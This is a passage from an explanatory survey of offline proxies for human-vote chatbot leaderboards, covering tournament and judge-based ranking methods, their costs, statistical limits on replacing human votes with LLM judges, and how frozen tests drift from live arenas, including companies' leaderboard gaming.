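A knockout tournament compares models directly without judging every pair. In *Arena-Lite*, Son, Oh and colleagues run a separate tournament for each prompt. A program shuffles the models into a random bracket, the judge compares the two answers in each match, and the winner advances. Eight models need seven matches: four in the first round, two in the second and one final. When the number of models is not a power of two, some skip a round. After the tournaments, the program fits a Bradley–Terry model to the matches from all the prompts.

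A single tournament identifies only a winner, but repeating it with random brackets over hundreds of prompts compares most pairs of models many times. With 19 models and 500 prompts there are 9,000 matches, or about 53 per pair on average. Stronger models play more matches because they are eliminated later, so more of the judgements compare models at the top of the ranking, which are often the hardest to separate. Comparing every model with an outside anchor would take 9,500 judgements, only 500 more than the tournaments. If the anchor is one of the ranked models, both designs take 9,000.

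Son and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation, where the tournament ranked models more accurately than an anchor did. The simulated match results followed the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out circular preferences, so the advantage must have come from better pairings. The anchor was a version of GPT-4 Turbo with a score of 1233, close to the top of the English leaderboard at the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found this kind of anchor to be the worst.

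A test with real judges gave smaller differences. Son and colleagues took 19 leading models of 2024 and used the prompts and anchor of the original Arena-Hard. The figures are median Spearman correlations with Chatbot Arena over 500 trials:

| Judge | One anchor | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.912 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.820 | 0.850 |
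| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.756 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.592 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.089 | −0.124 |

For the two strongest judges, using a tournament instead of an anchor gains 0.006, equivalent to undoing three or four swaps between neighbouring models. With 250 prompts and GPT-4o as the judge, the anchor did slightly better, at 0.963 against 0.960. Mid-sized judges gain more from a tournament, but switching from Qwen2.5 7B to GPT-4o mini helps far more than switching from an anchor to a tournament. The two smallest judges are too unreliable for either design.

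The final fit treats all matches as independent, but they aren't. A weak model reaches the second round mainly on prompts where it happened to write a good answer, so its later matches make it look stronger than it is. This probably narrows the gaps between models more often than it changes their order.

Adding a new model to a tournament is also awkward because it changes the brackets. Son and colleagues tried placing the new model by a method like binary search, in which it is first compared with a model in the middle of the ranking and then moves up or down. Using the top model as an anchor, and comparing the new model with it on every prompt, was more reliable.

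### Simulated arenas

Luo and colleagues built the WizardArena test to help train their own chatbots. It imitates a live arena more fully by matching every model against every other. Half of its 2,000 prompts come from 500 topic clusters, two from each. The other half are the 1,000 that GPT-4 Turbo rated hardest in a pool of 10,000. With 32 models, the test took 992,000 battles.

Luo and colleagues report 98.8% agreement with Chatbot Arena, the average of Spearman correlation (99.2%), agreement with confidence (99.1%) and separability (98.0%). Separability is calculated without human votes, so it should not count towards agreement with the arena. Only 23 of the 32 models had a human score, and those scores spanned 257 points.

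WizardArena ranked the top five models in the same order as the voters did, although only 39 points separated them. Most of its errors were among models in the lower half that the voters had rated close together.

WizardArena's scores match the human scores much less closely than its ranking matches the human ranking. Its scores for the same 23 models cover 501 points, almost twice the human range. In the English human ranking, Command R+ was 154 points ahead of Mistral 7B, which means it should win 71% of their battles. In WizardArena, the gap is 443 points, which means it should win 93%. A judge that is less noisy than the voters will stretch the scale like this. WizardArena's scores can predict a model's position, but a developer would need to rescale them before reading them as Arena scores.

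#### Systems that write their own questions

Some simulated arenas don't use a fixed set of prompts. In Auto-Arena, by Zhao and colleagues, one model writes the questions and two others answer them, criticise each other and ask follow-up questions. A committee of five models then discusses the debate and votes. To reduce the number of battles, the system uses Swiss-style pairing, in which each model meets a few opponents with similar results so far. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena's English scores on both nine and 15 models. Without the debates, the correlation on nine models was 0.87, but the difference is too small to be convincing with so few models.

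*DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to six AI agents that search the web and write reports. An examiner model collects fresh web pages, writes questions with checklists of correct facts, and makes the questions harder until one agent clearly wins. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from Search Arena, a live arena for such agents. With six agents, this means that exactly one pair of neighbours was in the wrong order, and the confidence interval by Fisher's method runs from 0.56 to 0.99. The agents in second to sixth place were within 17 points of one another in the human ranking, so getting most of them in order may be partly luck.

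When models write the questions, the resulting ranking can differ from the voters' ranking. In *LivingArena*, ten recent models tried to find questions that their opponents could not answer, and earned points both for answering correctly and for exposing failures. The resulting ranking correlated at only 0.41 with Chatbot Arena and at about zero with Auto-Arena's ranking of the same ten models. The disagreement with Chatbot Arena is partly deliberate, because voters do not reward a chatbot for writing good questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91% of the valid questions correctly but came last as a questioner because the judges rejected 30% of the questions it wrote.

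### Placing a new model among recorded battles

A developer with one new model does not need to rank the older models again, because human voters have already ranked them. JudgeArena, the program by Lushtaku and colleagues, uses 1,000 battles from a public LMArena release. The new model answers the recorded prompts, and a judge compares its answers with the older models' answers. A single Bradley–Terry fit combines the judge's verdicts with the human votes. The votes determine the strengths of the older models, and the verdicts place the new model among them. Because the new model is compared with many opponents, its score does not depend on a single anchor model.

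The judge grades both answers from 0 to 10. Instead of recording a win for the higher grade, the program turns the two grades, $s_A$ and $s_B$, into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If A gets a 10, its probability of beating B is 57% when B gets a 9 and 94% when B gets a 1. The Bradley–Terry fit uses these probabilities in place of wins and losses. If A scores one grade higher than B on every prompt, counting wins and losses would give A a win every time, and the gap between their fitted scores would grow without limit. Using probabilities gives A an expected win rate of 57%, which puts it 52 Arena points ahead. This counteracts the stretching seen in WizardArena.

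To check the method, Lushtaku and colleagues took 2,000 recorded battles involving 20 models and scored the models once from the human votes and once from the verdicts of the judge Gemma 4 31B. The two scores differed by 54 points per model on average. Using probabilities gave a clearly smaller error than using plain wins and losses. Some of the 54 points comes from uncertainty in the human scores, which have wide intervals because there are only about 100 prompts per model. Allowing for this uncertainty would reduce the average error to perhaps 45 points.

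An error of 54 points is too large for comparing leading models, since only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. A model that belonged in fifth place could easily receive an estimate above the leader's score or well below the fifteenth model's. The method is more useful for models whose scores are further apart. The eight small open models that Lushtaku and colleagues tested received estimates from 357 for EuroLLM-1.7B to 1103 for Qwen3.5-9B, and an error of that size would leave much of their order intact. The estimates for Olmo-3-7B-Think and Olmo-3-7B, at 886 and 854, are too close to settle which model ranks higher.

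The recorded opponents become less useful as they age. The votes in this release are from mid-2025, so a leading model of late 2026 would beat most of the recorded answers. Against opponents rated 300 points lower, it would win about 85% of its battles, and each battle would give about half as much information about its strength as a battle against an equally strong model.

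## What an offline run saves

In 2024, Ni and colleagues estimated what it cost to evaluate one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on the main offline proxies and in Chatbot Arena. Li and colleagues and LMSYS also published prices for some of the proxies. All the prices in this table date from 2024:

| Test | Prompts or votes per model | Cost per model | Time | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | About 58,000 votes | $2,937 | Several days for the first 5,000 votes | Visitors |
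| MT-Bench | 160 prompts | $10 | Hours or less | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 prompts | $10 or $24 | Hours or less | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 prompts, each in two orders | $20 to $25 | Hours or less | GPT-4 Turbo |
| MixEval | 4,000 questions | $2.30 | Hours or less | Answer keys, applied by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| MixEval-Hard | 1,000 questions | $0.60 | Hours or less | Answer keys, applied by GPT-3.5 Turbo |

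Visitors to the arena vote for free, so its price is hypothetical. Ni and colleagues took the number of votes GPT-3.5 Turbo had received and priced each at five cents, a rate from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had far more votes than a stable score requires. The researchers say a little over 5,000 are enough, which would cost about $250 at that rate, or ten times as much as an Arena-Hard run.

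Five cents also pays for very little of a judge's time. The graduate students who re-judged arena battles spent three to five minutes on each. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, 5,000 votes at that pace would cost about $6,700.

MixEval is cheap to run because its grader only has to match short responses to an answer key. The MixEval paper advertises 6% of the time and cost of MMLU, but by its own figures this is true only of MixEval-Hard. The full MixEval costs about a quarter as much as MMLU. WildBench is at the expensive end, at $89 according to the same paper.

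### The price of a run in 2026

Judging has become much cheaper since 2024. Lushtaku and colleagues report these prices per 1,000 judgements:

| Judge | Price in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | $0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash with Arena-Hard's instructions | $1.14 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | $4.07 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | $4.16 |

Gemini's verdicts cost more than twice as much with Arena-Hard's instructions, probably because the judge has to write its own answer before comparing the other two. A higher price does not mean closer agreement with voters, as Gemma's high kappa showed.

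An Arena-Hard run judges answers to 500 prompts in two orders, for a total of 1,000 judgements. Judging therefore costs between $0.25 and $4.16, with Gemini and the original instructions costing $1.14. If each judgement takes 20 seconds and 50 run at once, judging takes about seven minutes.

The developer also has to generate 500 answers. The anchor's answers come with the test, so they cost nothing. On LMSYS's 2024 leaderboard, GPT-4 Turbo's answers averaged 662 tokens, the word fragments that companies bill by. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 500 such answers cost $3.31, which brings the whole run to about $4.50. A reasoning model that generates 10,000 tokens per answer would cost $50 at the same price, so much more than the judging that a cheaper judge would barely reduce the total.

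### One-off costs

Building the test also costs money. Li and colleagues estimated that labelling 200,000 arena prompts for Arena-Hard cost $500 with GPT-4 Turbo and would cost $45 with the open model Llama 3 70B. They report that GPQA's expert-written questions, about 500 in all, cost more than $120,000. Arena-Hard was cheaper partly because the arena's visitors had already written the prompts for free.

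Checking the proxy against human votes can cost more than building it. The developer of a general chatbot test can check it against a public leaderboard and pay only to run the test on, say, 20 models. A hospital that wants a proxy for its own doctors' preferences has no such leaderboard. To get 1,000 votes per model for 20 models, it must collect 10,000 votes, since each vote compares two models. That costs $500 at five cents a vote, but about $13,000 if each vote takes four minutes at $20 an hour. The hospital can spread this cost over later runs only while the check remains valid.

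### Cutting the number of prompts

A smaller test can be as precise as a larger one if a larger share of its questions separate the models. If two models get different results on 10% of 4,000 questions, the test gives 400 useful comparisons. A subset of 1,000 questions gives just as many if the models differ on 40% of them.

MixEval-Hard keeps a quarter of MixEval's questions, costs a quarter as much to run and matches the arena's ranking better, especially among the top models. Ni and colleagues built five versions of MixEval, in which about 85% of the questions differed from one version to another, and a model's score typically varied by 0.36 percentage points. Using a random quarter of the questions, or 1,000, would have saved as much money as MixEval-Hard does, but would have roughly doubled that variation.

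Selection can also change the order in which a test puts the models. For the WildChat prompts chosen by BenchBuilder and the random ones, Li and colleagues' percentages imply these results on the 44 pairs of models that the arena could separate:

| Pairs that the arena separates | Selected prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same order as the arena | 39 | 25 |
| Opposite order | 0 | 9 |
| Undecided | 5 | 10 |

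The random set's main problem was its nine confident mistakes, and adding more random prompts would probably not have corrected them.

To cut a test this way, a developer first has to run several models on the full set to find the informative questions. If a model's mistakes helped select the hard questions, it is at a disadvantage against a newer model, because the selection favours questions the older model happened to fail. Selecting questions also does not remove a judge's bias.

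### Correcting a judge with a few human votes

A biased judge can rank strong models in reverse order. Suppose a judge's own answers to a set of yes/no questions serve as the answer key, and several better models get right everything the judge gets right. Whenever one of these models correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, its answer counts as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* and study how far a few human labels can correct such a judge.

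The usual method is prediction-powered inference. A judge decides many prompts, people vote on a small random sample, and the judge also decides that sample. The difference between the judge and the people on the sample is an estimate of the judge's bias, which the method subtracts from the judge's result on the other prompts:

$$\hat w=\bar f_N+(\bar y_n-\bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar f_N$ is the model's win rate according to the judge on $N$ prompts without votes. On the $n$ prompts with votes, its win rate is $\bar y_n$ according to the voters and $\bar f_n$ according to the judge.

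Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one, and the judge prefers the new model on 58% of 10,000 prompts. On another 400 prompts, voters prefer the new model 52% of the time and the judge prefers it 57%. The judge overstates the new model's win rate by about 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 58 − 5 = 53%.

The correction is itself uncertain, because it depends on only 400 votes. If the judge and the voters agree on 75% of those prompts, the corrected estimate is slightly less precise than the votes alone. The remedy is to give the judge less weight:

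$$\hat w_\lambda=\lambda\hat w+(1-\lambda)\bar y_n$$

The best weight depends on how strongly verdicts and votes correlate. In this example, $\lambda$ is about 0.49:

| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 58.0% | ±1.0 |
| Votes alone | 52.0% | ±4.9 |
| Full correction | 53.0% | ±5.0 |
| Weighted correction | 52.5% | ±4.3 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the judge's bias. With the weighted correction, 400 votes are as informative as about 530 without it, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add the equivalent of about 130 votes.

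### Why the saving is at most half

Dorner and colleagues prove that for yes/no scores, no unbiased method can be more precise than this weighted correction. With unlimited judge verdicts, the share of human labels it saves is $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Their main theorem limits this correlation. Let $b$ be the share of prompts on which the tested model succeeds, and $a$ the share on which the judge scores it correctly. Then

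$$\text{if } 0.5\le a\le b,\quad\text{then } \rho^2\le 0.5$$

So a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the human labels.

For example, suppose a model succeeds on 900 of 1,000 prompts and a judge also errs on 100. At best, the judge catches all 100 failures and makes its 100 errors on good answers, so only half of the 200 answers it marks as failures are real failures. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and the judge saves 44% of the labels. As the model's failure rate and the judge's error rate fall together toward zero, the saving approaches 50% but never exceeds it, because the judge still makes as many errors as there are failures to find.

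High agreement with human labels does not guarantee any saving. In this example, humans approved 90% of the answers, so a judge that approves every answer agrees with them 90% of the time. That judge saves nothing because it never identifies a failure.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The human labels are the truth, and people label a random sample of the prompts.
- The method must be unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, so it cannot assume that a bias measured on old models also applies to a new one.
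- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Otherwise, a judge could be more accurate than the model even if it were weaker overall.

A better judge can save more labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the maximum saving rises from half of the labels to three-quarters. Having the judge give probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helps in practice but does not raise the maximum for this method.

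Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on MMLU and on expert votes from MT-Bench. With yes/no verdicts, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. On MT-Bench, the saving with GPT-4 as judge came close to half for some models but never reached it.

#### Savings on arena votes

In a live arena, the theorem's condition often fails. A leading model may win only 55% of its battles while a judge matches two-thirds of the votes, so $a$ is larger than $b$ and the limit of one half does not apply. The actual saving is nevertheless smaller, because verdicts correlate only weakly with individual votes. If votes and verdicts both split evenly, $\rho=2a-1$, which gives:

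| Verdicts that match the vote | Votes saved, at most | Value of 100 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 104 votes |
| 67% | 12% | 113 votes |
| 75% | 25% | 133 votes |
| 85% | 49% | 196 votes |

The judges in DSArena agreed with about 67% of the votes, which means they could have saved about 12% of the votes. Cohen's kappa equals the correlation in an even split, so the best kappa in the JudgeArena test, 0.17, would save only 3%. Noise in the votes accounts for much of this limit on savings.

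Results are more encouraging for ranking whole sets of models. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) combined a few Chatbot Arena votes with many verdicts from LLM judges to give each model a range of possible ranks. These ranges contained the model's true rank by human preference more often than ranges based on the LLM verdicts alone.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun et al., 2026) extended the approach to arenas that show some pairs of models more often than others. The method gives more weight to votes on pairs that were unlikely to appear, so that frequent pairs do not dominate the ranking. In a simulation with ten models, 10,000 votes identified the best model with statistical confidence in 38% of trials when the arena paired models at random. Concentrating votes on the contenders for first place raised this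 to 52%, and adding judge verdicts on 30,000 more prompts raised it to 74%.

In a related test, the verdicts reduced the squared error of the models' scores by 36%, making 10,000 votes as accurate as about 15,600 without the verdicts. This gain is far larger than the table suggests for real judges. But Sargent and colleagues simulated the human votes with a reward model, which always votes the same way on the same two answers. Real voters are less predictable, so the gain in a real arena would probably be smaller.

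#### Placing a model without new votes

A developer can score a new model without collecting any new human votes by assuming that a judge's old biases still apply. In *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare human votes and judge verdicts on older models to learn how strongly each judge's verdicts respond to differences in human score and how features such as answer length sway them. They then use both to convert verdicts on a new model into a human score.

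In simulations, 500 verdicts on the new model gave a typical error of about 17 Arena points, compared with 31 points for 150 human votes on it. Extra verdicts had diminishing returns because the older models' human scores were also uncertain. Pooling votes and verdicts as if they came from the same kind of judge, as JudgeArena does, left a persistent bias.

The simulation was a favourable test because its judges behaved as the method assumes. One assumption is that the measured features explain any preference a judge has for a particular model. If a judge favours one company's models for some other reason, as Han and Kim's results suggest some do, the new model's score will be wrong no matter how many verdicts the developer collects.

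### Where the saving is real

Offline runs save money most dependably when the models compared are checkpoints from the same training run. A judge's bias does not affect the ranking if it raises every model's score by the same amount, and successive checkpoints usually write in a similar style. At $1.14 per run, judging twenty checkpoints on Arena-Hard costs about $23. The main danger is a change in training that makes answers longer or otherwise more appealing to the judge, because the bias then differs between checkpoints.

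Early screening can also save most of the human votes. A developer with twenty versions of a model could score them all with the judge and collect 1,000 votes for each of the three that score highest, which takes 3,000 votes instead of 20,000. This is consistent with the theorem because the developer no longer measures the other seventeen precisely. Little is lost if the judge's scores rule out the best version but keep one that is almost as good. However, if the judge systematically gives higher scores to the wrong style, all three versions may be poor choices. Collecting votes on a few rejected versions would help detect this.

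An offline run saves little when two models are closely matched. Distinguishing Gemini 4 Carbon from Gemini 4 Argon takes 9,500 direct battles, and a judge that matches 67% of the votes would reduce that to about 8,400. Even human votes often don't settle the order of close rivals. Sargent and colleagues point out that in October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

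Using the judge without any votes would be cheaper but riskier. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with people on a share $r$ of prompts, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only when their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. For a difference of one percentage point, agreement would have to exceed 99.5%. This is the worst case, and a judge whose errors affect both models equally can do much better. But a developer can't know whether the errors are equal without collecting human votes on both models.

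## Why a frozen test set and a live arena drift apart

People who build a proxy test usually check it against a live arena once, using the models and votes available at the time. Afterwards, model developers may train on the test's prompts, new models may reach its maximum score, and the judge model's provider may withdraw it. The arena changes too, as visitors ask about different things, old models disappear, and voters come to expect more. A correlation measured in April 2024 may therefore not hold for the models of late 2026.

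### How a fixed test ages

Contamination most harms tests with known answers, such as MixEval, because the answers leak along with the questions. Arena-Hard has no answer key, but a developer can still train a model on good answers to its 500 prompts, deliberately or not.

Arena-Hard's prompts came from Chatbot Arena, so some companies may have had them before Arena-Hard existed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a company serving its own model receives every prompt the arena sends to that model.

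LMArena has argued, mostly correctly, that models "can't memorize a test" when the prompts keep changing. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the arena had sent to Cohere's models. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by a fifth on average. But only 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies, whereas a frozen test reuses every prompt.

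Even without contamination, models outgrow a test. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists that model's results beside the best score so far on each test:

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick, released April 2025 | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 73% | 98% |
| SimpleBench (common-sense reasoning) | 28% | 95% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 4% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 0% | 96% |

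On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 97% has a margin of error of about ±1 point, so the test can barely separate models that score between 96% and 98%. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

Tests with an anchor have a similar ceiling, since stronger models eventually win nearly every comparison with it.

Anchors and judges also go out of service. The first Arena-Hard used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as its anchor. In the battle log that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed, that model's last arena battle was in June 2024, two months after the test came out. Arena-Hard still works without the model because it stores the anchor's answers.

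A judge is harder to replace, because it has to score every new answer and a different judge may agree with the voters much less closely. A developer who has saved all the old answers can have the new judge rescore them. Otherwise, the old and new scores are not comparable.

### New topics, new categories and retired models

The mix of languages in the arena's prompts has changed a great deal since 2023. Singh and colleagues found that the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but fell to 6.2% by January 2025. The first Arena-Hard remained entirely in English.

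Arena also changes how it calculates its rankings. According to its changelog, in October 2025 it removed prompts that merely looked like code from its coding category and applied the new rule to old votes. A month earlier, it had started to exclude voters with statistically abnormal voting patterns. A developer who validated a coding proxy in the summer of 2025 compared it with a ranking that Arena has since recalculated.

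By April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models that Singh and colleagues tracked had completely or almost completely stopped appearing in arena battles, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. Arena now promises a public list of all retired models. A retired model keeps a score based on prompts from when it was active, which becomes a problem if the prompts later change.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four models and two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on one task and the next 1,000 mostly on the other. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D was retired halfway through, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses. The final order of the four models was completely different from the order when D remained. Because the win rates were invented, the simulation shows that retirement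 can distort a ranking but not how much it has distorted the real one.

Testing a proxy on a mix of current and retired models has the same weakness, because the models' human scores come from different periods. In the log that Chen and colleagues used, 16 of the 33 dated commercial versions had left the arena before August 2024.

### Voters become harder to please

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. The company may have changed the model, or the users may have come to expect more. Chen and colleagues separated the two explanations by looking only at dated commercial versions and open models with published weights, which could not have changed. They excluded names such as "gemini-pro", which can refer to different models over time.

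That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 by visitors who did not know which models they were judging. Chen and colleagues used this equation to track how often visitors marked both answers as bad:

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt}=\alpha_p+\beta\,\text{Months}_t+\varepsilon_{ipt}$$

The left side is 1 if vote $i$ on pair $p$ at time $t$ was "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. Each pair has its own baseline, $\alpha_p$, and $\varepsilon_{ipt}$ is the unexplained remainder. The slope $\beta$ therefore measures how verdicts on the same two models change from month to month. Chen and colleagues estimated it for all the votes and for narrower comparisons:

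| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad", percentage points |
|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for prompt content, prompt length and follow-up turns | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Pairs judged over at least six months | 1.10 |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

A rise of 1.71 points a month is large relative to the average share of such votes, which was 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs with at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

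The last two rows suggest that individual voters became stricter and that newcomers arrived with higher standards. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws, which would look the same as higher standards in these data. The data also cannot fully rule out that the questions got harder, because the log contains labels for the prompts but not their text. Each "voter" is a network address, which several people may share.

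Voters' choices between the models changed much less. When they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and that share had no trend in 2024. The interval for the total change over seven months was about two points either way. The share did fall during 2023, by as much as 9.4 points, but those early months have few votes and few models.

If voters prefer the same models as before, a proxy that compares answers and was validated once can still rank those models correctly. Converting its results into Arena scores is riskier. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, and all other votes count as ties. If decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, the gap between the two models shrinks from 83 Arena points to 66, although neither model has changed.

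Tests that grade answers one at a time are more vulnerable to changes in voters' standards. A WildBench judge that applied the standards of early 2024 would keep giving a 5, the grade for a borderline answer, to answers that voters now reject.

Chen and colleagues also found a way to correct for rising standards. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 frequently judged models. When the researchers subtracted the monthly changes they estimated from other models' battles, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer who collects human ratings over several months can do the same by including a few unchanged models in every round.

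The study ends in August 2024. Voters can consistently prefer stronger models while their other preferences change. For example, they could grow tired of emoji. Arena calls human preferences "a moving target" and trains its reward model on both old and recent votes.

### Competing for a place on the leaderboard

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. Singh and colleagues argue that this has happened to Chatbot Arena. They combined data on about two million battles and found that a few companies had tested many unreleased models there. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The companies did not have to publish results for the variants they dropped.

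Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if all the variants are equally good. If each measured score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $N$ scores will on average be too high by

$$\text{inflation}=c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. After 1,000 votes, $\sigma$ is about 10 Arena points, so the best of 27 equal variants would look 20 points too strong.

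Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, but they report two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 from twenty. Arena, then called LMArena, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It calculated that the best of 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, while the formula gives 13. Arena added that the inflation disappears as new votes come in, which is true of the part due to luck.

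If the variants really differ, the winner keeps its advantage. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1069 and 1052, and Arena pointed out that this difference is well within the margin of error. Arena considers private tests useful because they help companies find their best model. But "best" here means most liked by arena voters, and a company that repeatedly selects for this may improve qualities that an offline proxy does not measure.

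Picking the best-scoring of many checkpoints is easier offline, and the resulting score inflation lasts longer. Arena-Hard scores have an interval of about ±2 percentage points, so the best of 27 equally good checkpoints would score about 2 points too high. New prompts in an arena would gradually correct this error, but rerunning the same 500 Arena-Hard prompts would mostly reproduce it.

#### Unequal access to data

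Companies also receive different amounts of arena data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7% and another 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Arena objected that a similar figure for open-source models left out open-weight ones such as Llama, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. This is close to the 38.6% total of Singh and colleagues' figures for the two groups.

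On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the smaller company Reka. The reasons for this difference are disputed. Arena said it favoured the best models, whichever company made them.

### The experiment with arena data

To find out how much arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each version saw about 166,000 examples. In the first, none came from the arena, in the second 30% did, and in the third 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B:

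| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The reported rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112%. The researchers consider this gain a lower bound because they did not tune the training and large companies have more arena data.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" interprets the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model adapted to the arena without becoming better in general. MMLU is a weak test of this, because chat training of any kind changes multiple-choice accuracy little. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on an equal amount of good conversation data from elsewhere. Such data might have raised the Arena-Hard score too, in which case the gain would have little to do with the arena.

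Arena's objection that 500 prompts and a judge model do not represent the live arena still applies, although Singh and colleagues could cite Arena-Hard's 98.6% correlation with human rankings. That figure comes from models that different companies developed separately, so it does not show that training one model to score higher on Arena-Hard would raise its live ranking to match. Similarly, vocabulary scores correlate with reading ability among schoolchildren, but a child who memorises the word list will not read much better.

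Arena's argument therefore also counts against using Arena-Hard to compare checkpoints, the task for which a quick proxy is most useful. If voters would not notice most of the 112% gain, developers relying on Arena-Hard would greatly overestimate the value of the new data. If Singh and colleagues are right that voters would notice it, Arena-Hard predicts votes well, but both its scores and the arena's partly reflect familiarity with the arena's prompts.

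A human test with a hundred votes could distinguish these cases. The gain equals about 200 Elo points, so if it carried over fully, the third version would win about 76% of its battles against the first. Until someone runs such a test, developers should be wary of Arena-Hard gains that appear after arena data is added but are missing from tests built on other prompts.

Developers can train a model to score well with automatic judges as well as with human voters. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that automatic judges can be gamed.

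### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta advertised this version's score of 1417 in its launch announcement but released a different version to the public. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted both the announcement and LMArena's statement.

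LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving a non-public version of Meta's Maverick model. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals'. In LMArena's test of the public version, Maverick placed behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*. On Epoch AI's index of capability tests, the public version ranked 15th of 101 models at its release.

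The two versions presumably shared most of their training, so tuning for voters probably accounts for much of the difference in rank. Meta never released the experimental version, so it is unknown how it would have done on capability tests.

Such a mix-up can also cause errors when validating a proxy. A developer who ran the public Maverick offline would have compared its result with the arena score of a different model. Suppose a proxy ranks 20 models perfectly, but the arena lists one of them in second place when the public version belongs in fifteenth. That error lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.86.

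Arena has since tightened its rules. A company that releases a model early on Arena's site must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. Arena marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until it collects enough new votes.

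### Is the human ranking a good standard?

Very few votes can decide first place. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated all the scores to confirm the result.

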